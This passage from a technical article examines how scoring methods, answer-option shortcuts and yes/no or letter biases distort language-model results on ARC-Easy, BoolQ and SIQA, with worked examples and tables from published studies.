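In the audit, the ten models were shown whole SIQA items and scored 86.7% on those where the options alone had been enough, and 73.1% on the rest. On ARC, the scores were 89.9% and 85.3%. The gap may mean that shortcuts inflate scores, or that items a model can solve from the options are simply easier. When Balepur and colleagues counted only the items with a shortcut, the advantage disappeared on SIQA and became a small disadvantage on ARC. Many of these shortcuts may have been lucky guesses, so the result is weak evidence that the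 models ignore real clues, but it does show that the items identified as faulty were not raising the scores.

Finally, the clue has to change the answer. If a share *s* of the items contains a clue, and a model would answer a share *a* of those correctly anyway, the clue can raise its score by at most

*s* × (1 − *a*)

Clues in 18% of the items can add at most 1.8 points to the score of a model that would get 90% of those items right without them. Weaker models can gain more. BERT-large scored 66% on SIQA. If it answered every item with a clue correctly, its accuracy on the rest was about 58%. If it would also have scored 58% on the items with clues had the clues been removed, the clues added almost 8 points to its overall score. This is an upper estimate for one fine-tuned model from 2019. A base model that has never trained on SIQA items has had much less opportunity to learn the clues.

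Inflated scores can still allow a fair comparison if both models benefit equally, but one may benefit more than the other. In the 2024 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, Llama 2 models' options-only scores rose with model size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger models may be better at exploiting artefacts or better at inferring the question, and only the first would be a reason to distrust their lead.

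### ARC-Easy and the clues that partial-input tests miss

None of these experiments gives a separate result for ARC-Easy. The closest evidence comes from Sugawara and colleagues, who used a small neural network to sort items by the first two words of the question, but that network is a poor guide to how well a large model could do with the answer options alone.

The audit's low rate of writing errors is probably roughly right for ARC-Easy, because the Easy and Challenge questions come from the same kinds of exam and one provider supplied most of both. The options-only scores are less certain to apply to ARC-Easy, because the two filter programs that separated the sets could have left one set with options that give away more about the answer.

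A low options-only score would not prove that ARC-Easy is free of clues, because a partial-input test can find a clue only if the clue lies entirely in the part the model sees. The co-occurrence solver relied on pairs of words, one from the question and one from an option. It answered more than three quarters of the Easy test items correctly with the question visible, but with the question hidden it would have had no pairs to count and could only have guessed.

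Small edits might not reveal that a model uses this clue either. If "barometer" becomes "thermometer" in the first question, the answer changes from "pressure" to "temperature". A model that ignored the question would get one version wrong, but a program that counts word pairs could get both right, because "thermometer" presumably appears often near "temperature". To catch such a program, an editor would have to write questions whose words appear more often near a wrong option than near the right one, like the question about luster in the Challenge set.

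## Answers a model prefers before it reads the question

A model's own preference for certain answers can raise or lower its score, even when the items contain no clues. On BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are "yes", a preference for "yes" raises the score.

Suppose model A is right on 95% of the items whose answer is "yes" and on 45% of those whose answer is "no", while model B is right on 76% of both. Their accuracies are the same:

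A: 0.62 × 95 + 0.38 × 45 = 76
B: 0.62 × 76 + 0.38 × 76 = 76

Model A misses more than half of the "no" items, and model B misses about a quarter of them. Balanced accuracy shows the difference because it gives the two kinds of item equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on "yes" items + accuracy on "no" items)

This comes to 70% for A and 76% for B. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, no matter how common that answer is.

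In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure for choosing a language model to grade other models' outputs, a task where one verdict is also often much more common than the other. They show that it ranks candidates in the same order as Youden's J, an older statistic that is the sum of the two accuracies minus one. J rises from 0 to 1 as balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, and is 0.40 for A and 0.52 for B.

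The gap between ordinary and balanced accuracy can be large in practice. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (November 2026) tests whether models can tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones when most of the steps are correct. It reports that Qwen3.5-27B, with solved examples in the prompt, had an ordinary accuracy of 84.85% but a balanced accuracy of 69.07%.

### Scores below the always-yes program

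Small base models often score lower on BoolQ than a program that always answers "yes". In the 2024 evaluation by Gu and colleagues, OLMo-1B scored 51.3% and Pythia-1B 56.8%.

A model that ignores the passage and answers "yes" to a random share *p* of the items has an expected accuracy, in per cent, of

62*p* + 38(1 − *p*) = 38 + 24*p*

A model that ignores the question scores 50% on BoolQ if it says "yes" half the time and 62% if it always says "yes". A rise from 50% to 62% during training may therefore mean only that the model has learned to always say "yes", in which case its balanced accuracy would stay at 50%.

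A model that scores near 50% on BoolQ may still have learned something. For example, a model that was right on 30% of the "yes" items and 86% of the "no" items would score 51.3%, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. It would have some ability to tell the two apart, but its strong preference for "no" would hide that ability in the overall score.

*Olmo 3* removed BoolQ from its main evaluation suite because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. This pattern appeared in tests of the last 50 saved versions of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and ten models from other developers. A complete swing changes the score by 24 points without any change in reading ability.

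A still smaller model can give the same answer whatever the question. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model. All eight versions ended up giving BoolQ's majority answer, so the researchers left the benchmark out of their comparison.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Recent studies of this preference mostly use other question sets, but they show how common it is and how much its direction varies. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "might". One question was whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. The models had to answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

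The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" or its accuracy on questions whose answer is "no", whichever was lower. A coin flip scores 50% by this measure, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%.

Some of the questions contained a negation, such as "Is it false that…?", which caused separate problems. The table shows results only for questions without a negation, because BoolQ's questions rarely contain one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

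| Model | Right when the answer is "yes" (%) | Right when the answer is "no" (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0 | 99.3 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.7 | 10.1 | 53 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51 |

The two strongest models in the table hardly lean towards "yes" or "no" on plain questions. Among the small models, Gemma 4 E2B leans heavily towards "no" and the other two towards "yes". If "yes" were the answer to 62% of these questions, as on BoolQ, Gemma 4 E2B would score 66% and Gemma 3 1B 64%, even though only Gemma 4 E2B can tell valid conclusions from invalid ones reasonably well.

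A model that says "yes" too often may be biased toward the word itself, toward the option that comes first in the prompt, or toward agreeing with whatever the question suggests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these causes by rewording moral dilemmas so that each factor varies independently. Across ten leading models and 1.35 million trials, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or its position, not from the moral verdict. An ordinary BoolQ score can't separate a bias toward the word from a bias toward the verdict, because "yes" always means that the statement in question is true.

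Bhatt and Ivanova's *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in all 12 open models tested on yes/no questions. The correct answer was "yes" for exactly half of the questions, and each prompt included two solved examples. The lean was measured as the share of a model's answers that would have to change for "yes" and "no" to be equally common.

For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, this share was 41% on bAbI, a set of simple reading questions such as whether Julie is in the park after she travels there. The model therefore gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. That answer was correct for only half the questions, so the model could have scored at most 59%, and it scored 59.0%. It must have been right almost every time it gave the other answer, so it could evidently read the stories much better than its score suggests.

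Other studies disagree on the direction. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested three models on factual questions in Chinese. With uncertain replies excluded, all three correctly answered more than 77% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and less than 65% of those whose answer was "no". The gap may not come from a preference for "yes", because showing that something is false can be harder than showing that it is true.

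*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares different phrasings of the same question. In English, answers equivalent to "no" became 31% to 203% more common, depending on the model, when the researchers replaced neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no". People, by contrast, tend to agree too readily.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-3 on BoolQ with the passage and question hidden, checking whether "yes" or "no" was more probable. The models with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters preferred "yes" and so scored 62.2%, while those with 6.7 and 175 billion preferred "no" and scored 37.8%. The preferred answer didn't change consistently with model size. These scores don't show how strong the preference was, because even a tiny difference in probability produces the same answer every time.

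### Four ways to compare the options

On ARC-Easy and SIQA, separate scoring favors short and common phrases regardless of the question. Evaluators use four formulas, three of which are meant to correct for this. In the table, *a* is the answer option, *q* is the question with any passage or situation, and *u* is a prompt without a question, such as "Answer:". The scores are averages over the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested in 2024.

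| Normalisation | Formula | ARC-Easy (%) | BoolQ (%) | SIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | log P(*a* given *q*) | 77.0 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| Per token | log P(*a* given *q*) / number of tokens in *a* | 76.5 | 77.4 | 56.2 |
| Per character | log P(*a* given *q*) / number of characters in *a* | 78.7 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| By the answer's own probability | log [P(*a* given *q*) / P(*a* given *u*)] | 70.0 | 70.5 | 53.0 |

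Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens or characters corrects for length. This choice affects SIQA scores most, with average scores differing by almost six points between raw and per-character scoring. StableLM2-1.6B scored 61.1% on SIQA with per-character scoring, while the far larger Llama 3 70B scored 59.7% with raw scoring. A reader who didn't know that the scoring methods differed would wrongly rank the smaller model higher.

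The last formula corrects for how common an answer is. Suppose a model reads that Priya has just snapped a cello string. It then gives "go home" a probability of 0.02, up from 0.01 without a question, and "fit a new string" a probability of 0.004, up from 0.00001. "Go home" has the higher raw probability, but the story made it only twice as probable and made "fit a new string" 400 times as probable, so the corrected score favors "fit a new string".

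### Several wordings for one answer

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of this correction because a model must divide its probability among all the ways of wording an answer. In their example, the question is what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may well give high probability to "bathtub", a sensible answer that isn't an option. That leaves less probability for the correct option, "whirlpool bath", which may end up below "puddle".

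They called this surface form competition. Their version differs only in the prompt *u*, which is a short phrase suited to the task, such as "because" when the options are causes. Many evaluators instead use "Answer:" for every benchmark.

The correction raised GPT-3's scores on most of the benchmarks tested, but not on ARC-Easy. The table shows the 2021 results in per cent. On BoolQ, per-token scoring gives the same results as raw scoring.

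| GPT-3 size | ARC-Easy, question hidden | ARC-Easy, raw | ARC-Easy, per token | ARC-Easy, corrected | BoolQ, raw | BoolQ, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 31.6 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| 6.7B | 33.5 | 58.2 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| 13B | 33.8 | 66.2 | 59.7 | 57.7 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| 175B | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

On BoolQ, the best result was less than two points above the score of a program that always answers "yes". The smallest model scored 58.5% when given the item, which was lower than the 62.2% it scored when it was given no item and chose "yes".

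The correction may lower scores on ARC-Easy because right answers there are evidently somewhat more common phrases than wrong ones. With the question hidden, models that picked the most probable option scored 32% to 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Dividing by an answer's own probability removes this advantage, along with some points that the model didn't earn by knowing science.

On the Challenge set, the same procedure scored only 21% to 23%, so the right answers there are slightly less common phrases than the wrong ones, and the correction raised scores at all four model sizes.

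A higher score after the correction doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the problem. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on that competition. Adding up the probabilities of all the listed options and subtracting the total from 1 gives the most probability that other wordings can have. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, competition can't have changed the answer.

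In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, adding it to "puddle" would give only 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath".

They tested six models on three other benchmarks. When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have changed the answer in at most 5% of the items. For models that benefited from seeing the options, dividing by the answer's own probability generally lowered accuracy. The correction is therefore mainly useful when the model can't see the options, and even then it can do harm, as the ARC-Easy results show.

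### The extra letter in "yes"

Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters changes some of the answers on BoolQ, even though "yes" and "no" are each a single token and shouldn't need a correction for length. Evaluators who follow Gu and colleagues' standard count the space before the word, so " yes" has four characters and " no" has three.

Suppose a model gives " yes" a log-probability of −1.2 and " no" a log-probability of −1.0. The raw scores favor "no". Per character, the scores are

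" yes": −1.2 / 4 = −0.30
" no": −1.0 / 3 ≈ −0.33

and the answer changes to "yes", only because the word is one letter longer.

The push toward "yes" is small when the model puts nearly all its probability on the two words, because " yes" then wins with a probability above about 45% instead of 50%. The push is much larger when both words are improbable. If " no" has a probability of 1%, " yes" wins with anything above about 0.2%.

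Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters can raise BoolQ scores, because it wrongly favors "yes" over "no" and most of the correct answers are "yes". In the 2024 comparison, OLMo-1B scored 51.3% with raw probabilities and 56.0% with division by characters, and Pythia-1B scored 56.6% and 61.1%. Seven of the 15 models had their best BoolQ score with division by characters. Gu and colleagues call the improvement accidental and recommend raw probabilities for BoolQ, but division by characters for ARC-Easy and SIQA.

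### Letters and positions

In joint scoring, the model answers with a letter, so the length and wording of the options matter much less. But it may be biased toward a letter, such as B, or a position in the list, such as the last.

On ARC-Easy and SIQA, such a preference usually lowers a weak model's score to about chance, because the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. Pythia-1B scored 24.0% on ARC-Easy with joint scoring and 33.5% on SIQA, about what it would score by always choosing the same letter or guessing at random.

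OLMo-1B scored 37.9% on BoolQ with joint scoring, far below 50% and almost exactly what a program that always answers "no" would get. If "no" is always option B, the score could come from a preference for the word "no", the letter B or the last position.

In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, preferences for letters on four-option exam questions from MMLU were weaker than preferences for "yes" or "no". For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, 4% to 15% of the answers would have had to change to make the four letters equally common, compared with 19% to 41% on the yes/no sets.

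Rotating the options is a simple remedy. The evaluator asks each question several times, moving every option along one place each time, until each option has appeared once under every letter. The option with the highest average score is taken as the model's answer.

Suppose that in the barometer item, a model gives "pressure" 2.0 points and "temperature" 1.5 based on its knowledge, then adds 1.0 to whichever option is at B. If "temperature" is at B, the model picks it, with 2.5 points. Over four rounds, each option is at B once and gains 0.25 on average, so "pressure" has the higher average score, 2.25 to 1.75.

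Shuffling the options removes a model's preference for a letter or position only if that preference is about the same in every round, and it multiplies the computation by the number of options. Gu and colleagues decided that the gain in reliability was too small to justify the extra computation. They test each model twice, scoring the answer options separately and then jointly, and keep the better result. A model that strongly prefers one letter therefore usually gets the score from the separate method.

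The solved examples in a prompt can also make a model prefer one option. If four of the five examples have the answer A, the model may pick A more often for the new question. Gu and colleagues therefore chose examples whose answers cover the options evenly.

### Calibration on an empty question

Another remedy is to measure the preference and then remove it. In a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, the evaluator replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. Any difference between these probabilities must come from the prompt or the model, since there is no question to answer. The evaluator then divides each answer's probability for the real question by its probability for the placeholder.

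Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7 on the empty question, and "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6 on a real one. The corrected scores are 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "yes" and 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "no", so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

However, a model may respond differently to "N/A" than to a real question. Bhatt and Ivanova compared this method with two that estimate the preference from real items. Batch calibration averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of test items and subtracts that average. Their own method, RBCorr, makes the same correction using 100 items with known answers, chosen so that each answer is correct equally often. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

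| Method | Four yes/no sets | Four groups of MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Empty question | +6.6 to +11.8 | −14.0 to −9.5 |
| Batch calibration | +6.0 to +26.5 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| RBCorr | +6.6 to +28.9 | −0.7 to +0.2 |

All three methods helped on the yes/no sets. The largest gain was on bAbI, where RBCorr raised the score from 59.0% to 87.9% by removing the preference that had made the model give the same answer 91% of the time. On MMLU, the empty question made the model's choice of letters far more lopsided, and its accuracy fell.

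None of these sets was BoolQ, where batch calibration has a further problem because "yes" is right more often than "no". A model that reads well should therefore give "yes" a higher average probability. Subtracting that average would treat some of the model's correct judgments as a preference and push it towards "no". RBCorr avoids this by using equal numbers of each answer, but it needs answer keys.

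The correction also has to be worked out again for every setup. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction with a different model or prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten.

### Why some evaluators leave the preference in

Gu and colleagues argue against correcting BoolQ scores. "Yes" and "no" are very common words, and the five solved examples show the model that it should use them. They think a competent model should then be able to produce the right one without help, and that the score should reflect the model's fault if it can't.

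Their results show that a correction can lower a score substantially. Dividing by the answer's own probability lowered Llama 3 8B's BoolQ score from 87.5% to 67.0%, although it raised Llama 3 70B's slightly, from 91.2% to 91.7%. But they estimated the preference from a bare prompt, much as the empty-question method does, and did not compare the methods that use real items.

Their argument is convincing when the aim is to measure how well a model answers questions as it stands, but weaker when the aim is to find out what a small base model has learned, as the bAbI result shows. Balanced accuracy would not have revealed that model's reading ability either, because with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items it is the same as ordinary accuracy, 59.0%. But separate accuracies for the two types of item would have been about 100% for one and 18% for the other, making the model's strong preference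 obvious. Evaluators can publish these two figures for BoolQ without running the model again or changing any of its answers.

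## Scoring each answer alone or showing all the answers

Switching between separate and joint scoring can change a score by more than most corrections for a model's preferences do. In 2024 tests by Gu and colleagues, Falcon-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 80.6% on ARC-Easy with separate scoring but 25.3%, about the same as guessing, with joint scoring. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored higher with joint scoring (97.7%) than with separate scoring (89.6%).

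### One question in both forms

One ARC-Easy question is "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the correct answer is iron.

In the standard that Gu and colleagues propose, the prompt for either method starts with five solved examples, followed by the new question. In separate scoring, the prompt then ends with "Answer:" on the next line. The evaluator adds "iron" and records the probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for the other three options. In joint scoring, the four options, labeled A to D, appear between the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters.

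The table uses invented numbers to show how this might turn out. The separate scores include the usual correction for length, where length includes the space before each word.

| Option | Log-probability of the option's text | Per character | Probability of its letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | −4.2 | −0.60 | A: 0.05 |
| iron | −1.5 | −0.30 | B: 0.70 |
| magma | −2.4 | −0.40 | C: 0.20 |
| quartz | −5.6 | −0.80 | D: 0.05 |

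This model answers "iron" both times, but the tasks differ. In separate scoring, the question mentions "the following materials", but none follow. In joint scoring, the model has to find its answer in the list and give the letter next to it, and a model that can correctly answer what the core is made of may still be unable to do that.

Small details of the prompt can make this harder. Many models use one token for a letter at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list, so that the "B" in the list is the same token as the "B" the model has to produce.

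### Questions that need the other options

The question about Earth's core can be answered without a list of options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives an example of one that can't, "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" One option is a puppy, which is the right answer if the others are a chicken and a lizard but not if they include a horse. An option like "none of the above" also makes no sense when the model isn't shown the others.

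Borchmann estimates that 21% of the questions in ARC-Easy and 31% of those in ARC-Challenge are hard to answer without seeing all the options. He used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the questions, guided by a list of examples, and does not report that people checked its labels.

Judging by the examples, the category of questions that need their options is broad. One example asks which tool is best for seeing the cells in an oak leaf, but most people would say "a microscope" without a list. GPT-4o also included a question about what best describes the structure of an atom. The share of questions that can't be answered without their options is probably lower than the estimates.

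Separate scoring can also work on such questions. If a model could only guess on 21% of the ARC-Easy items and got everything else right, it would score

79 + 21 × ¼ ≈ 84%

Llama 3 70B scored 89.6%, so if the estimate is correct, it must have answered at least half of those items correctly. The evaluator never showed it the options together but still compared their probabilities. After a question about the greatest mass, "elephant" is probably a more likely continuation than "puppy", because people write about the weight of elephants more often.

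### How much harder the Challenge set is

In *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (2025), Borchmann ran open base models on both ARC sets with both methods. On the Challenge set, Llama 3 70B scored 64.2% with separate scoring and 91.3% with joint scoring. Scores on ARC-Easy rose less, so the gap between the two sets shrank, in one case to about a sixth of its size under separate scoring. He concluded that the Challenge set had seemed hard mainly because of the scoring method.

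A sixfold reduction is the extreme case. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models without solved examples and found that the average gap shrank by about half. The table compares their averages with the scores that Gu and colleagues measured for Llama 3 70B. The last column is the error rate on the Challenge set divided by the error rate on ARC-Easy.

| Model and method | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
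|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, separate | 89.6 | 69.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, joint | 97.7 | 93.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Average of 22 models, separate | 62.6 | 41.5 | 21.1 | 1.6 |
| Average of 22 models, joint | 89.1 | 77.8 | 11.3 | 2.0 |

The gap in points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, but the ratio of error rates hardly changes for Llama 3 70B and rises for the 22 models. Borchmann is right that separate scoring exaggerates the gap. But the Challenge questions are still harder, since models get them wrong two to three times as often as Easy questions even when shown all the options.

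### Comparing scores from different laboratories

Many published scores come without the scoring method. Google reported 53.7% on Social IQa for Gemma 2 27B, and Alibaba reported 77.9% for Qwen 14B, a model about half the size. Borchmann measured both models with both methods.

| Model | Reported SIQA score (%) | Measured, separate (%) | Measured, joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.7 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
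| Qwen 14B | 77.9 | 56.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.2 | 51.2 | 72.9 |

In the reported scores, Qwen leads Gemma by 24.2 points. With separate scoring for both models, Gemma leads by 2.1 points, and with joint scoring for both, Qwen leads by 8.6. Most of the reported lead therefore came from comparing a joint score with a separate one.

Borchmann worked out which method each laboratory had used by checking which of his two measurements was close to the reported score. Qwen's reported 77.9% is less than a point from the joint score and more than 20 points from the separate one. Llama 3 70B's reported ARC-Challenge score (92.9%) matches joint scoring, but its reported SIQA score matches separate scoring. Meta apparently changed its method for ARC between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but kept the old one for SIQA.

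This kind of inference is usually safe because the two measurements are so far apart. It is weaker for Gemma 2, whose reported score is 4.6 points below even the separate measurement, so something else about the test must also have differed. He could draw no conclusion about several models because their developers had published only an average over commonsense benchmarks. He also seems to have mislabeled DeepSeek 67B's ARC-Challenge score as joint, since the reported 59.0% is close to his separate measurement (60.1%) and far from the joint one (84.6%).

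Separate scoring also hides differences between models on SIQA. Of the 12 models Borchmann lists, ten score between 49.4% and 52.5% with separate scoring, while all 12 range from 60.0% to 78.6% with joint scoring. Mistral 7B and the far larger Mixtral 8x22B score 50.9% and 51.1% with separate scoring, but 62.4% and 67.3% with joint scoring. This may be why the Gemma 3 models' SIQA scores, which Google measured with separate scoring, rise so little with model size.

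### The dispute over social intelligence

Researchers have cited low SIQA scores as evidence that language models lack social intelligence. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 up to 35 solved examples of the same question type and scored each answer separately. GPT-3's best score was 55%, more than 30 points below the human score.

GPT-3 did worse on questions about people other than the main character. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which suits Aubrey, instead of letting Aubrey know that she is appreciated. Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 lacked social intelligence and that making models larger was probably not the best way to provide it.

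Borchmann replied that the scoring method caused much of the gap. The people who took the test saw all three options, so it is unfair to compare their score with that of a model scored on each option separately. With joint scoring, the gap between Llama 3 70B and people on the development items falls from about 36 points to 14. The best models he tested scored about 5 points below people.

His argument is convincing for these newer models, but it doesn't explain GPT-3's low score. In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added a comparison of the two methods to their paper, using 400 SIQA items and no solved examples. OpenAI no longer provided the probabilities needed to score each answer separately for its two newest models.

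| OpenAI model (tested in March 2023) | Separate (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45 | about chance |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on example answers | 53 | about chance |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on human ratings | 55 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not available | 67 |
| GPT-4 | not available | 79 |

GPT-3 would have scored even lower with joint scoring. The lower score wouldn't have been evidence of less social knowledge, because the model probably couldn't use the letters that label the answers. Joint scoring added only five points to the score of the GPT-3.5 version tuned on human ratings.

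The second part of the 2022 argument was based on ToMi, a test of false beliefs with stories like the one about Nadia, whose brother moves her keys while she is out. GPT-3 got at most 60% of the questions about people's beliefs right, but 90% to 100% of the questions about where the object was. Guessing would give 50%. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were shown both options and still scored only 60% and 59% on the belief questions.

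Borchmann's results don't affect this second part, because it doesn't rely on SIQA. They show that a low SIQA score from separate scoring is poor evidence that a model lacks social common sense. But some of the errors do reflect a weakness in the model. Even with the options visible, GPT-4 was 7 points less accurate on questions about other people than on questions about the main character, so it had some of the same trouble as GPT-3 in telling people apart.

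### Why separate scoring survives

Even if joint scoring is fairer to strong models and closer to how people take the test, evaluators don't use it everywhere, because many small models, and larger ones early in training, can't answer with letters. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of seven of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested in 2024.

| Model | ARC-Easy, separate | ARC-Easy, joint | BoolQ, separate | BoolQ, joint | SIQA, separate | SIQA, joint |
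|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 63.4 | 24.0 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 33.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 80.6 | 25.3 | 78.2 | 48.1 | 60.1 | 33.9 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 75.3 | 69.6 | 82.3 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.0 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 82.0 | 54.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.6 | 97.7 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 65.6 | 78.9 |

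On ARC-Easy with joint scoring, eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28%, and the other seven scored more than 69%. Apparently, the models could either answer by letter fairly well or not at all. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since StableLM2-1.6B could do it and Falcon-7B couldn't.

Models seem to acquire the skill of choosing from a list of answers at a certain point in training. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as it trained. Its joint score, with all the answers shown, stayed at chance until the model had read about 400 billion tokens. It then rose above the separate score, with each answer scored alone, which was leveling off. The joint score alone would suggest that the model learned nothing for a long time and then suddenly gained knowledge, although it had been learning facts all along.

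Developers who choose training data by comparing small models therefore usually prefer separate scoring. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that prepares web text in many languages for training, uses it for this reason.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) supports this choice. The researchers looked for scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. They compared setups that differed only in format. With 26 models of two billion parameters each, separate scoring did better 76% of the time and joint scoring 20%. With three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. This comparison used Finnish and Norwegian tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about the three English benchmarks.

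Qian and colleagues also tried a hybrid format, which lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each. A model can then compare the options without connecting them to letters. The format worked well for the larger models on the Norwegian tasks, but evaluators seldom use it.

Some very small models can now answer by choosing a letter. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters on 1,000 ARC-Easy items. With joint scoring, four scored higher than they did with separate scoring, and three fell to chance.

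The weakest models may choose by position alone. HaluEval gives each question a true answer and an invented one, and the published order always puts the true answer first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed it. When each answer was scored separately, it got 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Solved examples can change which method gives the higher score. When Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Easy without examples, it scored 67.4% with joint scoring and 55.0% with separate scoring. With ten examples, the joint score fell to 37.9% and the separate score rose to 70.0%. The larger Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 92% with joint scoring, while its separate score rose from 63.8% to 79.1%.

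### Why BoolQ gains little

On BoolQ, strong models get about the same score with either method. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 91.2% with separate scoring and 91.7% with joint scoring. The options are always "yes" and "no", so showing them gives the model no new information. A model also doesn't need to compare several plausible answers to decide whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. Borchmann recommends joint scoring for nearly all multiple-choice benchmarks but sees no reason to use it for BoolQ.

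Joint scoring can greatly lower weaker models' scores on BoolQ, because they have to turn a "yes" or "no" into a letter. Llama 2 7B fell from 86.1% to 57.5%, below the score of a program that always answers "yes". The same model scored 70.6% using letters on ARC-Easy, so a model that can use letters on one benchmark may not be able to on another.

### Keeping the better of two scores

Gu and colleagues keep the higher of a model's two scores, which is usually the separate score for weak models and the joint score for strong ones. Each model is therefore scored with the method that better shows its knowledge. The rest of the setup is fixed, including the five solved examples. When the researchers replaced three of the examples and slightly changed the prompt's wording, the ARC-Easy scores of five models varied by at most 1.5 points.

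Taking the higher of two scores overstates performance slightly, because it rewards luck. If a model guesses on 1,000 SIQA items, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the higher of two independent scores is on average 0.8 points too high.

More seriously, the rule can compare two models by different methods. On SIQA, the older OLMo-7B gets its separate score of 56.5%, while the newer OLMo-7B-0424 gets its joint score of 76.1%, so the newer model appears to lead by 19.6 points. It trails by 1.6 points with separate scoring for both models and leads by 41 with joint scoring. The published lead combines any improvement in social knowledge with the newer model's newly acquired ability to answer by letter.

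The higher score also isn't necessarily more informative. Qian and colleagues point out that Gu and colleagues chose their settings by convention and by the resulting accuracy, without testing how well the scores track a model's progress.

The same change to a model can raise its score under one method and lower it under the other. Abbas and colleagues compressed their eight models by storing the parameters less precisely. On HaluEval, the strongest compression raised SmolLM2-1.7B's separate score by 9.8 points and lowered its joint score by 13.6. Across 64 such comparisons on several question sets, including ARC-Easy, the score changes under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10. Random noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77.

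Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing both scores. Gu and colleagues do this in their appendix, and in their main results they mark every score that comes from the joint method. Readers can then compare two models by the same method and see whether one of them can't answer by letter.

### Choosing the method for each item

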